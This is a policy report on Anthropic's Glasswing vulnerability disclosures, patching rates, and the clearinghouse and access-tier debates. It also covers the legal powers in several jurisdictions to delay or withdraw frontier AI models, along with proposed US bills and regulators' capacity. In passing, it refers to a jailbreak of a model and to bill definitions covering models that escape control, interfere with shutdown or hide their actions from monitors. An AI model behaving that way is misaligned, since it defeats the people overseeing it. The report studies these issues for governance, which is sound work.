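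By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws by then, and maintainers had patched 75. Maintainers also receive reports from researchers on the code-hosting site GitHub, who are reporting flaws privately at record scale, according to Evans's *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026).

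Maintainers spend as much time on bad reports as on good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Claude's severity ratings are little help to maintainers deciding what to fix first. Among findings that both rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way.

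The flood of vulnerability reports is also weakening private disclosure. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*), so attackers can read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

Sending fewer, better reports may get more flaws fixed. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, though he is promoting his own service and his figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

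Companies that fix their own code move faster still. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to wait for volunteers. Once a company has a patch, progress depends on how quickly its customers install it.

### Two counts of the fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers that were not marked as fixed, so by this count maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data.

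Both figures come from Anthropic. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the company's public ledger of findings. The 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The choice of count affects the trend most. VulnCheck described fixing as stalled because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, but the broader count rose by 208 over the same period.

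Anthropic sent more than half of its reports after early September, so the 12% figure includes many that maintainers had less time to fix. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported before then, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of those older reports, despite having had at least eight weeks for each. Some of the other older reports may be false alarms.

The public can't check most of this. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The ledger partly addresses this by listing a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint. A match can show that the company hasn't rewritten the finding,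 but not that the flaw was serious.

### Whether defenders used the time

The best sign that they did comes from Microsoft, a large partner. It fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The total doesn't show how many of the flaws Microsoft needed Mythos to find.

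The record is much weaker for open-source software. On 4 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AI Security Institute found comparable to Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. By then defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for almost seven months, long enough to fix about 90% of the flaws at the patching rate assumed in the delay model. But on 2 November, nearly 4,500 of the findings Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

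Totals for the whole software industry can't settle the question. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, of which attackers exploited about 1.4%. That share has barely changed while the number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the year's recorded flaws to Anthropic, or about 0.5%.

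Attackers have exploited two of those 442 flaws, compared with about six expected at the general rate. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. It could also mean that defenders patched them in time, which is the purpose of early access, or that attackers haven't got to the newer ones yet.

There is no comparison with similar defenders who didn't have the model. Some flaws could clearly be found without it. Maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them, and the company has marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates, though some of these may repeat Anthropic's own findings.

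Glasswing's growth offers a rough test of whether earlier access helps organisations fix more serious flaws, or fix them faster. About 50 organisations had the model in April and May, and about 150 others got it from June. If both groups disclosed how many serious flaws they fixed each month, and how quickly, outsiders could compare them. The groups differ in size and industry, so a regulator would get a more reliable comparison by admitting similar organisations in random order. In May Anthropic announced that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and related software, but it did not give the total number fixed.

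### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse should stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

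Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and it coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the Treasury and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, introduced a tool to spot duplicate reports and help confirm flaws.

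There seem to be no published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or whether any were patched sooner because of it. Spotting duplicates would save maintainers some work, but it wouldn't give them more people to write patches. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that analysts were already asking at launch whether the programme could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

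Companies may also be reluctant to take part. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A legal guarantee that regulators won't use the reports as evidence against the bank would help. So would strong protection for the data, since a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service.

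### Who is left outside

The open-source projects that most need help may be the least able to use it. Anthropic offers maintainers free scans, but *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That limit is sensible, because a volunteer with 50 unread reports gains nothing from 50 more. Overloaded projects need something else, such as money to pay people. Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security will help pay for patching, but in model credits. TNW points out that credits help only projects that already have people to do the work.

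The June order tells CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a small water company usually buys its control software and can't rewrite it, so it would probably gain more if its supplier had early access and someone helped it install the updates.

Foreign allies depend on both the developer and Washington for access. Anthropic announced its expansion to more than 15 countries on the same day Trump signed the order, and ten days later the Commerce Department's letter cut off every foreign user. RUSI warns that this unpredictability will push other countries towards open-weight models and AI of their own. Excluding allies can also hurt Americans. For example, an American power station with German-made controllers is safer if the German engineers can scan the controllers'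 code.

Partner status is also worth money, because a security company with Mythos can find flaws that its rivals miss and advertise that it did. RUSI asks who sets these tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. Without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it was turned down for failing a security check, competing with an existing partner or falling out with the administration.

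Giving everyone access would create another risk, because any partner could leak. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The developer can shut down a stolen account, but it can't take back a stolen list of unpatched flaws. Giving customers scan results instead of the model reduces the risk from stolen accounts, but attackers could still steal the results.

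### Should the criteria be public?

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so they could, for example, admit any organisation that maintains software many hospitals use, whatever its size or connections. The federation also wants independent research centres to help assess models, while government agencies make the final decision on which models are covered.

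Anthropic's rules for free scans suggest that this can work. The company publishes the main factors, including how exposed a project is to remote attack and how many other projects depend on it, and still considers each application individually.

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A criminal group could set up a front company to fit published criteria, or work out which organisations have access and attack them. Fixed rules might exclude an unusual organisation that officials need to bring in quickly, and would give rejected applicants something specific to challenge. These arguments are strongest for the details of the security checks but weak for the basic criteria, since many partners' names are already public and an attacker can easily guess that they include large software companies.

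A regulator could therefore publish which functions qualify and how to appeal, but keep its fraud checks private. It could allow urgent exceptions if officials record their reasons. Given the patching figures, it could also consider whether applicants can fix the flaws they find. A partner that finds 1,000 flaws and can fix ten a week needs almost two years to fix them all, and during that time anyone who obtains the list could exploit the flaws that remain.

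### Early access in biology

The biological equivalents of Glasswing's partners would be vaccine developers, disease-monitoring laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. The DNA companies are the closest match because they could use a model before its release to look for dangerous orders that their screening software misses, then update the software, much as the Microsoft-led team did.

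Vaccine developers would need to use a model for years, so a standing programme for vetted researchers, like the one Anthropic runs for Mythos 5.1, suits them better than a short head start before a public launch.

Leaks would be more serious in biology than in cybersecurity. To test its screening, a DNA synthesis company may need the model to produce sequences that an attacker would want, and if one leaked, no equivalent of a software patch could protect the world's population. The developer could instead run the model on the company's behalf and return only a warning about each suspicious order. For the few tests that need the sequences themselves, it would make sense to give access to a handful of specialists and vet each of them as well as their employer.

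## Legal powers to delay or withdraw a model

A developer can ignore a hold unless a law lets officials enforce it. None of the jurisdictions below requires every frontier model to pass a government test of its hacking and biological capabilities before launch. Officials rely instead on export law, rules for products already on sale, or the developer's cooperation.

| Jurisdiction | Who can stop a model | Before or after launch | Test | Length | Appeal |
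|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department, if export law applies | Either | National security or foreign policy | No fixed limit | Inside the department; little court review |
| California and New York | Nobody, under their frontier AI laws | – | – | – | – |
| European Union | European Commission | Mainly after | "Necessary and appropriate" to enforce the rules for models | No fixed limit | EU courts |
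| China | Cyberspace Administration | Either, for public services | Mainly illegal or politically harmful content | Until the provider passes or corrects the fault | Administrative review, then the courts |
| Britain | Nobody with a power written for AI models | – | – | – | – |

### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department gave no public legal basis when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under them, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a draft rule or a comment period. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein considers the June order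 the first time it enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

He found the authority plausible, but its strength depends on what the department was trying to control. It most easily covers model weights, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration soon rescinded the rule. A control on weights would not restrict users of a hosted model, however. It would mainly affect Anthropic staff who are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

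The department could instead treat dangerous answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that explains how to build such a tool arguably qualifies, but harmless answers don't. On this reading, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's classifiers can't reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

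The broadest theory is that using the model from abroad is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it, although Congress sometimes legislates just to clarify the law. Anthropic and the department resolved the matter by negotiation within 18 days, leaving the legal question open.

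The order stopped everyone from using the model because it depended on nationality, which a website can't detect. An IP address gives only a rough location, and the order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Checking passports would have taken time, and the department can fine an exporter that breaks the rules by mistake. If 100 million foreigners tried to use the model and the checks caught 99% of them, a million would still get through.

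The Export Control Reform Act sets no expiry date for such a letter, and a company has few ways to fight one. The Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. The company can appeal within the department, and it can still ask a court to rule that officials violated the Constitution or acted outside the statute altogether.

Export regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the Biden rule exempted published weights. Export law may therefore give regulators less power over a developer that publishes its weights than over one that sells access to a hosted model, even though publishing weights is harder to reverse.

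### Why an executive order can't create preclearance

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers they already have. It can't ban a private company from selling a product. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, after President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither.

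Even if Trump deleted the clause in Executive Order 14409 that disclaims mandatory licensing, the NSA would still have no statute under which to forbid a launch or punish a company for going ahead. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report large training runs and share test results. It relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry, which did not include a power to veto a release.

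A president also has other, more limited ways to get a model delayed or withdrawn. Agencies can refuse to buy from a company that skips a voluntary review, and the Commerce Department can use export law where it applies. Officials can also simply ask, as they did with GPT-5.6, but a request becomes legally risky if it carries a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the government dislikes. That precedent would help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech.

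### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment stops the US government from restricting speech without a strong reason. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it protects model weights. The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

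Code that is protected as speech can still be regulated. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against websites that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the law was aimed at what the program did, not at the ideas it expressed. Courts allow such laws if they serve an important interest and don't restrict much more speech than they need to.

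Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because nobody can learn a method by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, much as they publish data, and a court that saw publication as part of a scientific exchange might protect it.

A model's outputs raise a different free-speech problem. The model itself has no free-speech rights, but users have a right to receive information, and a developer expresses something when it decides how its model should answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech, though other judges may disagree.

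If a release is speech, a hold is a *prior restraint*, which stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts almost never allow one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A hold on a model could lose its purpose in the same way if a rival reached the same capability.

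Licensing systems for speech must also meet procedural requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short fixed deadline and a prompt court decision, and put the burden of proof on the censor. An open-ended hold on a model's release, based on secret criteria, would fail all three requirements.

A regulator would therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting a function, such as building working exploits, than for banning publication of a model because of the information it might convey. Limits on a hosted model are probably easier to defend than a ban on open weights, because they can leave most of the model's harmless answers available. This is a problem for regulators because an open release, unlike a hosted one, cannot be undone.

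### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't let the state delay a launch. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law can still affect a release date indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it has published. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards work, and releases it before they do, California can sue. The state cannot sue on this ground if the developer made no such promise.

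The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

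Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, SB 315, which Amodei groups with the other two as transparency legislation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act provides the clearest power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

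A developer that notifies a regulator about a model can launch it without waiting for a reply. Most leading American developers, but not Meta, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time of launch, though it can send the full version up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim report. The code covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the Commission should at least receive evidence about dual-use abilities around the release date.

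Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may discuss the problem with the developer first and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge binding decisions in the EU's General Court, but a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

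In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act. They would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and would not change the start date for these powers.

The Commission can bar a hosted model from the EU market, but the developer may keep selling it elsewhere, and a recall can't delete copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### China

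China has something closer to preclearance, though only for services offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launch, and it can take several months. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies can also order a provider to suspend a service after launch. Chinese law lets companies ask for an administrative review and then sue, but the courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

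Officials learn little from the assessment about a model's abilities in hacking or biology. The national standard lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Testers draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check whether the model's answers are acceptable. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws could still pass, because testers don't ask it to attack anything. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but it isn't binding.

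The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to controlling weights that a Chinese company publishes for foreign users. Export law would be the more natural route, as it was for the US government.

### Britain

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers, but no law requires companies to give them access to models. The AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers and can't block a release, whatever it finds. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on companies building the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly delayed a bill.

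Other laws cover parts of the problem. Ministers can control electronic transfers of listed military and dual-use technology, but the lists were not designed for general-purpose models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would let ministers give these businesses directions on national security grounds, but it doesn't create a test for new models.

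### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would replace improvised orders with a defined emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would not require routine approval before launch.

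The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model escaping control, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or help with a weapon that isn't publicly available. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending. A licensed outside assessor who finds such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

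The secretary would act in two steps, first issuing a provisional order and then a final one. The provisional order could take effect at once, based on a preliminary judgement, and would lapse after 45 days at most. Before issuing it, the secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, with the burden of proof on the government. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

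If this had been the law in June, a provisional order served on Anthropic on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order issued then could have run until 25 October. The total of 135 days is slightly longer than the 120-day hold in the delay model's main example, but Fable 5 was back after 19 days. Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a hold as short as the one in June could end without a judge examining the facts. If a court treated a release as speech, this delay in review might also be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*.

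It is doubtful that the June jailbreak would have met the test. Officials would have needed a written case that it could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's defence that other models could do the same thing would have only partly helped. The bill excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but it doesn't count other AI models as sources. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" assistance, a phrase the bill doesn't define.

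The emergency power would also be the only legal power that any official, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent a repeat of June only if the government gave that risk as a substantial reason for the restriction. An official who cited ordinary export concerns, such as a model reaching a foreign military, might still be able to use the older power.

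Another weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold officials could raise but not lower. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold. The secretary could not suspend those models under the bill, however dangerous they were, and the exclusivity clause would not protect them from export controls.

An order would cover copies that the developer modifies and, by default, later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. It would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

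### The AI Kill Switch Act and bills without a veto

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on the same day. The bill deals mainly with AI that escapes control. It would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had happened. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

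This would be a poor tool for deciding when to release a model. A test showing that a model was very good at hacking would not count as an incident, and incidents during structured testing are excluded. If a criminal used a released model to cause enough damage, officials might be able to act on the ground that the developer hadn't intended it, but only after the harm was done. The bill covers companies that offer a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only publishes weights might fall outside it.

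Orders would have no fixed end. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The Great American AI Act, a wider discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, relies on disclosure and audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists no emergency power to stop a model. The draft would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year and require large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the override could cover the three state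 frontier laws.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the effectiveness of this requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

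### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic has made three proposals since June for a government power to block models, each with different limits. The June framework, published with Amodei's essay on AI policy, covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The government could "block or deter" a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm from biology, hacking, loss of control or automated AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

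Amodei compared the system to aircraft testing. A government agency could test the models itself or authorise private organisations to do it. The Decoder reported that the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. Anthropic believes Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as this framework.

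A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, which leaked in October, would give the government much narrower power to block models. The government could block a model only over an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or of outside evaluators.

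Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm of failing to block one. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and it would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves.

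There is a reasonable case for requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect, since Anthropic had grounds after the June letter to want protection from officials who dislike it. But a court hearing takes time, and if the developer is about to publish its weights, a decision that comes a day after publication is useless. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the order take effect before a hearing and making it expire, although it delays judicial review for too long. Hashim also considers Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

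*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company promised to revise it.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block commercial releases, training and internal use that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". He would require a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This proposal is broader than the October draft because it drops the word "imminent" and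 because an administrative process suggests that an agency rather than a judge would make the first decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | Test | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government, after outside testing | Release, before or after launch | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Four named risks; protection against political favouritism |
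| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders; hearing, then courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A model in operation | A covered incident has happened | Proportionate action; reconsideration, then appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge | Release or use | Imminent threat to over 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | The department must prove its case first |
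| Amodei's principles, November | The government | Release, training or internal use | Unacceptable risk to the public | A "well-defined administrative process" |

### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

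Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI a top priority. To pass a law, they still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate on safety. The FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties, would be an early test of both predictions.

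## What a regulator would need to know

An agency with the legal power to delay a model's release still needs the knowledge to choose a sensible release date. That choice takes six judgments, and the model's test scores help with only some of them.

| Judgment | Main evidence | Skill needed | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Cyber ranges, attacks on real software, biology exercises | Evaluation engineers, vulnerability researchers, virologists | Developers, AISI, CAISI, specialist groups such as Irregular and SecureBio |
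| Do its safeguards hold? | Attempts to break them; how fast the developer responds | Adversarial testers | Developers, AISI, CAISI |
| How fast can defenders act? | Patching records; timelines for vaccines and DNA screening | People who have run software repairs or public-health responses | Software companies, CISA, health agencies |
| Who would misuse it? | Intelligence, police cases, developers' abuse logs | Intelligence and crime analysts | The NSA and allied agencies, police, developers |
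| When will rivals match it? | Past lags, foreign computing capacity, signs of theft | Forecasters and statisticians | Epoch AI, AISI, CAISI, intelligence agencies |
| What does delay cost? | Lost sales, users' lost work, defenders' lost time | Economists | Developers have most of the data; nobody has a good estimate |

Government testing centres concentrate on capability and safeguards, but in the delay model the other judgments can move the best release date just as much. The best hold in the main example is 120 days. It falls to 60 if the public loses twice as much from each day of delay as the model assumes, and rises to 180 if the public loses half as much. The example also assumes that defenders halve the number of flaws every 60 days. If they take 30 days, the best hold is again 60 days. If they take 120, it is 240, unless a rival arrives first. An agency with excellent hackers but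 nobody who has run a patching programme could miss the best date by months.

Intelligence analysts matter for a similar reason. The 90-day hold in the earlier example breaks even only if about 40% of the harm would come from people who couldn't cause it without the new model. No benchmark can measure that share, but analysts who follow criminal groups could at least estimate it.

### What the agencies have

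| Body | Budget | Staff and pay | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | A small staff; federal salaries usually stop just below $200,000 | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| NSA (US) | Classified | Classified | Up to 30 days with covered models, if developers agree |
| CISA (US) | About $3 billion a year, for all its work | About 3,400 in early 2025; roughly a third left within a year | Through partner programmes and other agencies |
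| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year, before a further £120 million announced in October | More than 100 technical staff; most earn up to £145,000 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Legal power to evaluate models since August 2026 |

CAISI would be the obvious home for an American release regulator, but it is poorly funded. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computing.

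It also lacks a permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the director of NIST took over as acting head. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had also stopped publishing its research, after releasing assessments of three Chinese models earlier in the year. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

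Its independence is in doubt too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Those two offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the move goes ahead, a model's testers would answer to officials who may already have asked for a hold. ABC News adds that some observers see an advantage, because closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

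CAISI's access to models has improved. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The House science committee unanimously approved a bill on 25 June to establish CAISI in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both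 amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

A rough calculation suggests that $20 million is too low. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each review occupies 12 specialists for a month. That is 240 person-months, or 20 people reviewing models all year. Allowing for leave, training and building new tests might double the number to 40, at a cost of $12 million before any spending on computers, secure buildings, economists or forecasters. Launches also cluster, as when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and reviewing both would have occupied 24 specialists at once.

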